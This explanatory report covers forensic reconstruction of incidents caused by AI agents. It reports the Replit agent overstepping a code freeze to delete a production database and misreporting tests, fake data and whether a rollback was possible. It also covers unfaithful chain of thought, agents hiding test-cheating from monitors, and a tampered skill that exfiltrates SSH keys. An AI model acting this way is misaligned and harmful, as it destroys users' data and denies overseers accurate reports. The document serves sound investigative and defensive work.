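# How investigators reconstruct incidents caused by enterprise AI agents

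## What an agent does and what records it leaves

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act on other systems as well as answer questions. Companies use agents to write code, search mailboxes, answer customers and change database records. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, while 21% reported a mature way of governing them.

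When an agent deletes the wrong data, sends confidential text to an outsider or pays out money that nobody owed, someone has to work out what it did and how it came to do it. This work, called incident reconstruction, usually relies on records that nobody designed for the purpose. The evidence is spread across the developer, which makes the model or the agent product; the deployer, which puts the agent to work and gives it access; and the operators of any other systems the agent touched.

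### The agent loop

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. When a person types an instruction, the harness sends the model much more than that instruction. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the input in OpenAI's coding agent Codex includes general instructions for the model, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, standing instructions gathered from several sources, and the current working directory. The person's message comes last. OpenAI's server adds its own system message and determines part of the input's order.

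The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as a shell command or a database query. The harness runs the action, appends the output to the input, and sends the combined text back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. One instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model itself executes nothing, so the evidence available depends on which system runs the operations it requests. Anthropic's documentation page for programmers, *How tool use works*, describes two arrangements. For most tools, the customer's own code runs the operation, so the customer can log everything about it. For a few, including web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation and the customer receives a report of what ran and what came back.

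An agent's call to a protected system normally carries a token, a secret string that lets its holder act there with set permissions. The token may belong to an account created for the agent or to an employee whose access the agent uses. The payment system or database that receives the call checks the token, but it does not receive the instruction, documents or earlier steps that led to the call.

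### Four questions

A reconstruction has to answer four questions:

1. What happened: which actions, on which systems, in what order and with what effect?
2. What had the agent seen: what was in the model's input when it requested the action?
3. Why did it act: what in that input, in the model or in the set-up led to the request?
4. Who allowed it: whose token did the call use, who granted it, with what limits, and did anyone approve the action?

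*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) describes the central problem as comparing what the agent did with what the user "requested, knew, or intended". No single record covers both sides of that comparison.

### The records, layer by layer

The conversation is the exchange of messages between the user and the agent, held by the deployer's chat platform or the vendor of the agent product. It shows what the user asked for and what the agent reported back. This bears on the fourth question as well as the first, because a user who asked for a deletion is in a different position from one who asked for a status report. Investigators should not expect the audit log (a platform's record of who did what to which resource, and when) to contain the conversation. Microsoft documents that the audit log for agents companies build in its Copilot Studio product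 contains only an identifier for the conversation thread, and that a separate product attempts to retrieve the text.

The full model input is everything the harness sent at a given step: instructions, conversation history, earlier tool results and retrieved documents. It is the only record that settles the second question directly. The harness could save it, and the developer receives it whenever the model runs on the developer's servers, but often neither keeps it. Gruber and Hilgert examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and found that it does not store the input it assembles for the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, recommends recording the model's name and the length of its input, but makes recording the input itself opt-in. The developer may also keep its copy only briefly. *Incident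 Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it.

A complete record of the conversation does not show what the model received at each step. When the input grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, including encrypted content that the deployer cannot read. At step 200, the model may therefore be working from a summary of what it received at step 3. Similarly, an agent with access to ten thousand files may have received only two paragraphs from one of them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record format that lists the passages that entered the input rather than those the agent could have looked up.

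The chain of thought is text that the model writes while working towards an answer or an action. It is the most direct evidence on the third question and the hardest to rely on. The developer controls how much of it anyone else receives. Codex, for example, gets back a readable summary and an encrypted block. Even the full text is limited as evidence because, as Ezell and colleagues note, the stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. If someone asks for an explanation afterwards, as a user did following the 2025 database deletion on the coding platform Replit, the answer is new output and not part of this record.

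The transcript, the step-by-step record of one agent run, consists mainly of tool calls and their results. Whoever operates the harness holds it. It shows what the agent attempted, with which arguments, and what came back, so it helps answer the first question and part of the second. Because the transcript is recorded on the agent's side, an investigator will want to check it against other evidence. The system in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* compares the agent's account of its steps with those of three outside observers (one on the connection to the tools, one in the command shell, and one watching the file system) and scores how well they agree.

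Identity and token logs show who issued a token, what received it, which permissions it carried, and when it was used. The deployer's identity system or its cloud provider holds these logs, which are the main evidence for the fourth question. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what an agent incident report needs. The list includes the identity behind every tool call, and whether the agent was acting with a particular user's permissions or under its own account. Ezell and colleagues also include how the agent got its access, since the user or developer may have supplied a credential, or the agent may have opened an account itself.

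The target system's audit log belongs to whoever runs the database, mail service or payment platform, which may be a third company. Because the log is independent of the agent, it is usually the best evidence on the first question. An entry for Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, identifies the user, the time and place, the content Copilot accessed and the agents involved. Microsoft keeps these entries for 180 days by default. But a success recorded in the log means only that the system processed the request. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that a service returning HTTP 200, the standard web code for a successful request, is no evidence that the action was correct.

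Host and network logs record processes, file changes and connections on the machine where the agent ran. The deployer's security team or hosting provider has them. These logs can show actions missing from the transcript, for example when the agent starts a script that does things the harness never logs.

The last type of record is surviving state, which includes backups, database snapshots, code history, old configuration files and the agent's own memory files. The deployer or its hosting provider holds most of this. Comparing a backup from before the incident with the current database can reveal a deletion that no log captured, and code history can show which instructions were in force on the day of the incident. However, memory and configuration may have changed between the incident and the examination.

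Logging systems cover these layers unevenly. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and found that the systems they compared commonly retain the inputs, outputs and timings of individual operations, while fewer retain reasoning or permissions. A long, detailed log may therefore be little help in answering the third and fourth questions. Few of the systems combined records from inside the agent's software with records taken at its boundary. The review shows which records the available tools often lack, but it does not measure what companies keep, because the systems are research designs.

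The law may not fill the gaps in these records. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems and requires the logs to be kept for at least six months, but these provisions now apply from December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the Act does not specify which fields to log for tool calls, memory changes or delegation, and that six months may run out before anyone notices a compromise that built up slowly.

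### An invented example: the wrong refund

The following invented case involves a real type of error. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists tests in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

A retailer uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer reports that a €42 kettle, part of a €418 order, is cracked. The agent refunds the full €418, and six records of the incident survive.

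| Time | Layer | Held by | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Conversation | Retailer's chat platform | Customer writes that the kettle in order 7731 arrived cracked and asks for the money back |
| 14:02:14 | Full model input | Retailer's harness log | Customer's message, order details, and a retrieved refund policy dated March: for damaged goods, refund the order |
| 14:02:18 | Chain-of-thought summary | Retailer's transcript, as received from the developer | Policy allows a full refund for damaged goods; refund the order total |
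| 14:02:19 | Tool call and result | Retailer's transcript | Refund of €418 on order 7731; result: success, refund number R-5520 |
| 14:02:19 | Token log | Retailer's identity system | Harness used a token for the account "support-refunds", limit €500; head of support approved the grant on 3 June |
| 14:02:17 | Target system's audit log | Payment company | Refund R-5520, €418, account "support-refunds", status: success |

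The payment company's entry has an earlier timestamp than the call that caused it because the company's clock runs slightly behind the retailer's. Such mismatches are common when records come from several systems. Investigators can still match the two entries by their shared refund number.

With all six records, investigators can reasonably answer every question. The agent refunded the whole order when it should have refunded one item. Its input included the March policy, which the retailer had replaced in June with a rule that allows a refund only for the damaged item. The rule cited in the reasoning summary was in that input, so the old policy is the most likely cause, and the search index that still returned it needs to be fixed. The head of support had allowed the agent to pay out up to €500 without a second person's approval.

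Without the full model input, the investigator can still find the June policy in the policy store and see that the reasoning summary cites a rule the policy does not contain. There are at least three possible explanations: the search index returned an old page, the model treated text that someone had placed in an order note as an instruction (prompt injection), or the model made the rule up. Each calls for a different repair, and the investigator cannot tell from the surviving records which one is right. The investigator can no longer answer the second question and can only guess at the third. Running the same search again will not help much if the retailer has since rebuilt its index. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Agent Incident Forensics* describes a similar hypothetical refund in which the company edits the prompt four times, changes the model and reindexes its documents before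 anyone asks about the refund.

Now suppose the investigator has the model input but not the token log. The transcript and the payment company's entry still match, so the investigator can answer the first question by showing that the agent made the payment. But if nine employees also use the account "support-refunds", the investigator cannot show that anyone meant the agent to have the power to issue refunds. The head of support may have granted the token, or the harness may have picked up one that an employee left in a configuration file. The fourth question therefore remains open, and the investigator cannot tell whose decision needs correcting.

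### Why an ordinary intrusion inquiry falls short

Investigators of an intrusion look for an attacker, the weakness the attacker used and the harm done. The basic facts they need are which command ran and under which account. For the refund, one line in the payment company's log records both, showing a refund issued under the "support-refunds" account. The command and the account were valid and nobody had broken in, so investigators who stopped there would find nothing wrong except the amount.

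A paragraph of text in the model's input triggered the refund, but the tools used to investigate intrusions do not collect that text. According to *AgentSight* (2025), tools that trace the agent's application do not record what happens outside its own process, while tools that monitor the operating system record those actions but lack the context needed to distinguish a harmless task from a malicious one. The text may also have arrived long before the damage. *Towards an Agent Operating System* describes an outdated memory record at step 3 that surfaces as a failure at step 18, so a search limited to the minutes around the failure can miss the cause.

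The account name is also weaker evidence than usual. Investigators ask whether a human employee was at the keyboard when their account was used, but an agent can act with a genuine token whether the account's owner ordered the action or knew nothing about it. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user, and that whether this counts as a security incident depends on the threats the deployer set out to guard against.

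Rerunning an agent is also less conclusive than rerunning a suspicious program, which will often do the same thing again on the same machine. Gruber and Hilgert warn that identical inputs to an agent may not leave identical traces, because the model, its surroundings and the growing input jointly determine each step. If the retailer restored the March policy and reran the complaint twenty times, and the agent refunded the full order in seventeen of those runs, that would be good evidence that the old policy tends to produce the error, but it would not prove that the policy caused the error in the original incident.

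## The agent's own explanation as evidence: the Replit deletion

After an incident, the person working with the agent usually asks it what happened, because the chat window is already open and the logs are stored elsewhere. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit emptied a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. He questioned the agent and posted its answers on X. Those answers became most of the public evidence, and at least one of them was false.

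### Lemkin's trial of Replit

Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting software businesses. Replit's customers describe an app in ordinary language and its agent writes and runs the code, a practice called vibe coding. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows Lemkin's posts by date. On 12 July he described building a prototype in a few hours. On 17 July he reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. According to The Stack, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

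In his next, angrier posts, he complained that the agent had spent a whole day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a test of the code. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code. On Replit a freeze was only a written request, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from running a command anyway. The project had a file of standing instructions, replit.md, and the agent's later replies cited two of its rules, which were to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show all proposed changes first. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by Lemkin's company, SaaStr, called enforcing a true freeze "simply impossible" on the platform at the time.

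On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his production database, which held the app's live data. In its first message about the loss, quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025), the agent did not mention any action of its own. It wrote that the database "appears empty" and that "something happened" since the last login to clear the data.

Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin pressed the agent, asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent's reply, quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), repeated his question almost word for word as a statement: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze." In further replies, the agent named a command, gave the number of lost records, and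 said it had "panicked instead of thinking". When Lemkin asked it to score the severity of its actions out of 100, it answered 95.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. He tried a rollback anyway, and within about a day of reporting the deletion he posted that it had worked.

### What each claim rests on

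Press reports ran these statements together, although they came from different people and had different support.

| Claim | First source | Other public support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Agent's replies, in Lemkin's screenshots | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it; a restore brought the data back |
| A freeze was in force | Lemkin's posts | Agent's replies; Masad acknowledged the complaint about freezes in general |
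| The command was `npm run db:push` | Agent's reply | None |
| 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies lost | Agent's reply | SaaStr repeated the figures |
| The agent "panicked" at empty query results | Agent's reply | None |
| Rollback was impossible | Agent's reply | None; the restore refuted it |
| The agent lacked Replit's internal documentation | Masad | SaaStr repeated it |
| The agent invented 4,000 people | Lemkin, in a LinkedIn video | Earlier posts by Lemkin about fake data |

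The evidence that the deletion happened is fairly strong. Masad wrote that a Replit agent "in development deleted data from the production database", an admission against his company's interest. But he began the post by mentioning that Replit had seen Lemkin's thread, so he may have relied partly on it, and he published no log.

The details are weaker evidence. SaaStr's article repeats "1,196+" with the plus sign, which suggests that the company copied the number from the chat and did not count the restored records. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work. Lemkin had posted on 17 July that he was three and a half days into his latest project, so the claim can be right only if the contacts had taken months to collect. People do, however, use phrases like this when they apologise for losing data.

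The command is more informative, if the agent named it correctly. `npm run` runs whatever script the project's configuration lists under the name that follows. By convention, a script called `db:push` changes the tables in a database to match the definitions in the code, which can involve dropping tables or columns. An agent could therefore destroy data while trying to update a table's structure. To check whether that happened here, an investigator would need the configuration file from that day and the command's output.

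In SaaStr's version of the panic story, the agent saw queries return no results and then ran destructive commands. But in that case, the data may have been gone before the command that supposedly deleted it, or the agent may have queried the wrong place. The order of a few lines in the transcript would settle this, but nobody has published them.

### The fabricated records

In his posts, Lemkin complained about fake data, fake reports and the misreported test before he reported the deletion. Hackaday also puts his struggle with synthetic data first. Many accounts instead describe the invented data as a cover-up of the deletion, including SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025).

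The figure of 4,000 comes from the LinkedIn video that The Register summarised, in which Lemkin listed creating a 4,000-record database of fictional people among the agent's *other* errors. The summary does not date those records or connect them to the lost contacts, so the claim that the agent made up 4,000 people to hide the deletion goes beyond its first source.

Lemkin contributed to the confusion. In the thread about the deletion, he wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it" and then moved on to the unit tests, according to *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025). The best evidence for a cover-up of the deletion is the vague "something happened" in the agent's first message, but an agent that had found an empty database and not connected it with an earlier command could also have written that. The eleven warnings in capital letters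 also appear in different contexts. SaaStr links them to the code freeze, while The Register mentions them after the invented people. At Lemkin's request, the agent also wrote an apology letter, which he described as full of half-truths. If Tom's Hardware has the sequence right, it wrote the letter the day before he discovered the deletion.

### The restore

The successful rollback was the decisive evidence because it tested one of the agent's statements against the system it described. The evidence that the restore happened is also testimony, but both sides agree on it, and Lemkin reported it even though it weakened his own complaint. The two sides disagree about who recovered the data. Fortune reported that Lemkin did so manually, whereas a Fast Company interview with Masad, quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

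Published documentation gave reason to doubt the agent's statement before anyone tried the rollback button. The Stack quotes Replit's quick-start guide, which described a rollback as reverting "any database changes and AI conversation context" along with the code. Two months before the deletion, Soto (2025) had explained the mechanism in *Replit App History*, written for Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases. Each checkpoint recorded the state of the database as well as the code, and Neon typically kept up to seven days of history, so Replit could rewind to any moment in that period.

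According to the May 2026 version of Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user chooses to include it, and restoring a production database requires a separate procedure. An investigator who read only that version, and not the one in effect at the time of the deletion, might conclude that the agent had been mostly right.

The false statement kept circulating. On 23 July, several days after Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Athrappully reported the same day that Lemkin had no way to reverse the changes.

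A rollback can damage evidence too. Replit says it discarded later changes and returned the conversation to its earlier state, and Soto adds that it also reverted the agent's memory. It is unknown whether Lemkin lost part of his transcript this way, but an investigator in his position should export the conversation and copy the empty database before restoring anything. An investigator might also have used Neon's history to find the time of the deletion, by opening the database at successive moments until the records disappeared. With seven days of retention, this would normally have been possible only until around 25 July.

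### What never became public

Lemkin posted screenshots of selected replies but, as The Stack pointed out, not his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Replit did not release the command log, the database log or the model's input. Without these, nobody outside the two companies can confirm which command ran, what the agent had read just before it, or whether the two rules in replit.md were still in its input at that step. The date is also uncertain, since Lemkin's post of 18 July places the deletion at the end of the previous day's work, while Athrappully dates it to the 18th.

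It is also unclear which of the two Claude models issued the command and which one later explained it. If they were different, the first-person apology came from a model that had not issued the command.

### Replit's response

Masad replied on X on 20 July that the deletion was "unacceptable" and should never have been possible, which put the fault in the platform's design rather than in Lemkin's instructions. Replit had given each app a single database for both experiments and live data. SaaStr accepted a small share of the blame because it had never considered that the two might share a database.

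He announced that Replit was starting to separate development and production databases automatically, and that it would later add staging environments, where a team can try a change before release. He noted that Replit already had a one-click restore. He said the agent had made the false statement about rollback because it lacked the right internal documents, and that Replit would force it to search them. He also promised to refund Lemkin and to add a planning and chat mode in which the agent could not change the code.

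Replit delivered at least part of this. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of company blogs, records the database separation and the improved use of documentation that same month, and PulseAugur, a news aggregator, carries Replit's later announcement of Plan Mode. By 2026, Replit's *Development and Production* stated that the agent could not modify the production database. However, the same page says that when the user publishes the app, changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, including deleted tables, also apply to production. SaaStr's separate reservation was that a planning mode gives users a safe place to talk but does not enforce a freeze once building resumes.

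Masad also promised, according to NDTV, that Replit would "conduct a postmortem to determine exactly what happened", but none appears to have been published. Replit's later posts describe features. For example, Brewster and Chávez's *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine* covers the technology behind the company's reversible file systems and databases. The remedies are therefore the best available indication of what Replit thought went wrong. They concern access and documentation, and leave open why the agent ran the command.

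### Why a later explanation is new text

When Lemkin asked the agent why it had acted, his question started another pass of the loop. The model had no stored motive, only the text from the earlier step that the harness still included. Some of the internal states that led to the action may form again when the model reprocesses that text. But an answer can sound convincing without drawing on those states, because the training data contains many human explanations of accidents, and a person who wiped a database might well write that they panicked.

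The wording of the question is also part of the agent's input. Lemkin's question already mentioned the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, and the answer contained the same three things. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, criticised him for forcing the agent to admit fault. Accusations also create a problem for investigators, because each one stays in the conversation and influences later answers. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* informally demonstrates the effect of wording. The blogger asked the chatbot to explain why it had recommended that a startup hire a giraffe as chief executive, though the conversation in question never took place.

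A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get the correct answer, 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. This single example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often.

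A second experiment comes closer to Lemkin's question. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted an unrelated word into a model's reply as if the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey artificially activated the concept behind the word inside the model, at a point before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having chosen it. The model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, so such reports are not always guesswork based on the visible text. But the reason it gave was false, because the experimenter had inserted the word. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an artificially activated concept in only about 20% of trials, even under the best settings.

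A model's chain of thought can omit things that influenced its action, even though the model writes it before acting. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a hint at an answer. The hints included a user's opinion and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Investigators cannot apply these percentages to a current agent, because developers have since replaced both models and exam questions are very different from database work. Even so, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a planted instruction,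 for example, is poor evidence that the instruction had no effect.

### What the account can still contribute

The agent's statements are still useful evidence. An agent whose input still contains the transcript can often report correctly which commands it ran, just as it could summarise any other document. Lemkin's agent, once pressed, gave a command name, a file of instructions, record counts and a claim about empty queries. Replit could have checked each of these against records it held, namely the shell log, the project's code history, the database before the deletion, and the query results in the transcript. Lemkin could refute the agent's claim about rollback because it was just as specific. The agent's statement that it "panicked" can't be checked in this way. Investigators also need to separate the claims they can check from those they can't in the "confession" that followed the PocketOS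 deletion in 2026.

Reasoning that the agent wrote at the time can be even more useful. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) studied a coding agent that sometimes cheated to pass its tests instead of solving the task. A second language model acting as monitor caught about 60% of the systematic cheating when it saw only the agent's actions, and about 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. What a model writes about its intentions can therefore point to misconduct that its actions alone would not reveal, though the absence of any stated intention to cheat proves little. In the same study, training the agent against such a monitor could teach it to keep cheating while leaving the intention out of its reasoning, so the value of this evidence depends on how the developer trained the model.

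How an investigator phrases a question also matters. If investigators ask the agent to list every command that touched the database, in order and with its output, they can compare the answer with a log. Unlike Lemkin's question, this request doesn't suggest the conclusion. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should not have relied on what the agent told him about the database and would now challenge it.

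## Reading transcripts and files from the agent's machine

Replit kept its agent's records on its own servers, so Lemkin could not check the agent's answers against them. Many other agents run on a computer the user or the company controls, where an examiner can copy the files directly. Gruber and Hilgert worked out how to do this for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. OpenClaw takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and it can run shell commands, send email and control a browser.

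Researchers installed OpenClaw on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and performed one action at a time, such as sending a message or adding a calendar event, saving an image of the disk after each. They compared consecutive images to find which files each action had created, changed or deleted, and read the source code to learn what the files meant. An examiner can use the resulting record of which actions affect which files on a real machine, but it covers only one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and OpenClaw changes quickly.

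### Collecting the files

Almost everything sits in a hidden folder called `.openclaw` in the user's home directory. The main exception is the runtime log.

| Location | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `openclaw.json` and its `.bak` copies | Current and earlier settings: model, permissions, chat channels |
| `workspace/*.md` | Standing instructions, a profile of the user, selected long-term memory |
| `workspace/memory/` | Daily memory notes |
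| `agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl` | Transcripts: messages, reasoning, tool calls and results |
| `agents/{id}/sessions/sessions.json` | Index of sessions, with model, chat channel and any parent session |
| `cron/jobs.json` and `cron/runs/` | Scheduled jobs and the history of their runs |
| `subagents/runs.json` | Temporary list of helper agents |
| `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | Runtime log |

The runtime log is the most urgent file to copy. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files more than 24 hours old, so restarting an agent two days after an incident can destroy the log. Transcripts last longer. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw removes it from the index but keeps the transcript file, adding "deleted" and the time to its name.

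The folder also contains working passwords and tokens, including the keys for the model provider and the Telegram account, so anyone who copies it for an investigation also gets the agent's access.

### Settings and memory on the day

Backups of the settings file help examiners establish which settings applied during the incident. Each backup carries the time of its last change, so an examiner can compare the latest one from before the incident with the next to see what changed. It is harder to establish which tools the model could use, because OpenClaw does not record this explicitly. In Gruber and Hilgert's tests, the runtime log listed the available tools but not the session name, so they had to match the lists to sessions by time.

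OpenClaw itself inserts one memory file into the model's input, and the agent has a standing instruction to read the two most recent daily notes. OpenClaw does not save the assembled input, so an examiner has to rebuild it from whatever survives. When the agent reads or edits a file with its own tools, the transcript keeps the text involved, which sometimes lets an examiner recover an old version of a memory file. The transcript does not record changes the user made to the file in a text editor. The examiner should also look for transcript entries that mark where the harness summarised a long conversation.

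A transcript can contain more than the user saw. With Google's Gemini models, OpenClaw sends the user only the text that the model marks as its final answer, and leaves the reasoning and the details of tool calls on disk. A user may therefore honestly deny having seen a deletion that the transcript records in full.

### Building a timeline

OpenClaw gives every tool call an identifier and stores the result under the same identifier. The call contains the tool's name and arguments, and the result contains the output, the time and an error flag. For shell commands, the result may also include an exit code, a number the program returns when it finishes, normally 0 for success.

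Suppose the transcript shows call 17, a command to delete the folder `reports`, at 09:14:02, and its result, with exit code 0, at 09:14:03. The examiner can place the deletion within that second. If the result is missing, the transcript shows only that the model requested the deletion, and the examiner has to check the disk or another log to find out whether it happened.

The examiner next works out who or what started each action. A transcript entry labelled "user" does not always come from a person. When OpenClaw's main agent hands a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript records the main agent's instructions as user messages. A real Telegram message, in contrast, carries a header with the sender's name and account number and the time. To identify a helper's session, the examiner checks whether the session index lists a parent for it and searches the main agent's transcript for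 its session number. The call that started the helper, which also contains the task, is in that transcript. The separate list of helpers may no longer include the session, because by default OpenClaw clears entries from it about an hour after creating them.

Scheduled jobs can run in the main conversation or in their own session. In the main conversation, their actions may appear between two of the user's messages, as if the user had prompted them. An examiner can use the run times in `cron/runs/` to identify these actions, but can't rely on that folder alone. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to `HEARTBEAT.md`, a file of things to check periodically.

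One suggested method is to sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started itself, and those nobody can classify. Sorting them takes interpretation, and the timing of messages is a poor guide. For example, if a user asked in March for a weekly clean-up and the agent deletes the wrong folder in June, the deletion may have no message immediately before it, even though the user requested the clean-up.

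The runtime log also records the start and end of each tool call, with the same identifiers as the transcript. Gruber and Hilgert's free software for examiners compares the two and flags differences. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript may mean that someone edited the transcript, though a crash might leave the same gap. A call missing from the log means little if the log has passed its 24-hour limit.

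Agreement between these two records is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same program writes both and an agent that can run shell commands may be able to change both. Investigators of the PocketOS deletion could check the hosting company's infrastructure logs, but when files are lost on a single computer, investigators have fewer outside records to check.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

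In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, when it lost the files in a folder he had set up for experiments. The damage was small, but the evidence is better than in the Replit case because Gupta published more than selected screenshots. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and links to a purported record of the full session.

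Gupta had asked the agent to rename its working folder and move the existing files into another folder, "anuraag_xyz project". The agent ran a command to create that folder beside the working one, treated it as successful, and began moving files. When Gupta could not find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo its work, but the agent could not find the files. It then wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful.

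Gupta's own account gives the same sequence and adds an explanation of how his files were overwritten, which a WinBuzzer article in the AI Incident Database repeats. The Windows `move` command puts a file into the destination folder if that folder exists, but otherwise treats the last part of the destination as a new name for the file. Microsoft's manual shows a similar command in PowerShell, the newer Windows command line, moving and renaming a file in one step. According to Gupta, each of his files therefore took the same new name and replaced the one before.

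In a hypothetical example, an agent tries to put three files from one folder, `notes.txt`, `plan.txt` and `app.py`, into a new folder called `archive`. The new folder is not created, and the commands run in a mode that replaces files without asking.

| Command | Left in the working folder | Found in the parent folder |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir ..\archive` (fails) | `notes.txt`, `plan.txt`, `app.py` | Nothing new |
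| `move notes.txt ..\archive` | `plan.txt`, `app.py` | A file called `archive`, with the text of `notes.txt` |
| `move plan.txt ..\archive` | `app.py` | `archive`, now with the text of `plan.txt` |
| `move app.py ..\archive` | Nothing | `archive`, now with the code from `app.py` |

Every move succeeds, so the agent receives no error after the first line. Listing the parent folder after `mkdir` would have exposed the mistake before any file moved. So would the command's exit code, if the harness had passed it on and the model had used it. After the first move, a listing would have shown a file where the folder should have been, with two of the three originals still safe. A backslash at the end of the destination would also have helped. A user tried this in the Hacker News discussion of the case, copied on the site frontpage, and got an error saying that Windows could not find the path.

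It is less certain that Gupta's files disappeared this way. He wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command and that AI had helped him analyse it, so his account of the mechanism relies partly on another model's explanation. Commenters on frontpage also found that the Microsoft page he cited did not describe the behaviour he claimed.

Their stronger objection concerns the command itself. The agent's first move command used an asterisk, which stands for all files in the folder. One commenter wrote that Windows won't move several files to a single file name, while another claimed that Windows creates the missing folder. If the move had failed, the files would have stayed where they were, but commenters who read the session noticed that only subfolders remained after the command. If the files had overwritten one another, one file with the new folder's name should have survived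 beside the working folder, but a commenter who searched the recorded output found no such file.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a failure to check the new folder than for the overwriting. Windows records file changes, including renames and deletions, in a journal on its standard NTFS disks. An examiner with the computer could probably have used this journal to find out what happened to each file, if someone had copied the journal before newer entries replaced the old ones.

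### What the operating system records

A transcript may omit what a script does while it runs, such as which files it opens. The operating system can record these actions because a program has to send it a request, called a system call, to start another program, open a file or make a connection.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker has tampered with a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that helps an agent with a type of task. The skill checks citations, and it now tells the agent to run `sync_cache.sh` before reporting. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then carries out the expected check. The transcript shows this as one command that finished successfully, but the system calls show the program `curl` opening a private key and connecting to an unfamiliar address. Incomplete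 transcripts were also a problem in the inquiry into OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, where the harm reached another company.

The AgentSpy system runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and records system calls and network traffic from outside the agent's own software. The recording covers every program the agent starts, and every program those programs start. AgentSpy applies fixed rules to these records and raises an alert when, for example, a process reads a private key. It also summarises each run by counting the commands run, the files used and the other computers contacted.

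To compare two runs, AgentSpy converts the counts into proportions. It adds up the smaller of the two proportions for each resource and divides by the sum of the larger ones. A run that contacts one host ten times and another twice has proportions of 5/6 and 1/6. A run with twice as many contacts in the same ratio scores 1 against it, meaning that they match. A run that divides its contacts equally between the two hosts scores (1/2 + 1/6) divided by (5/6 + 1/2), or 0.5. AgentSpy does the same for commands and files and averages the three scores.

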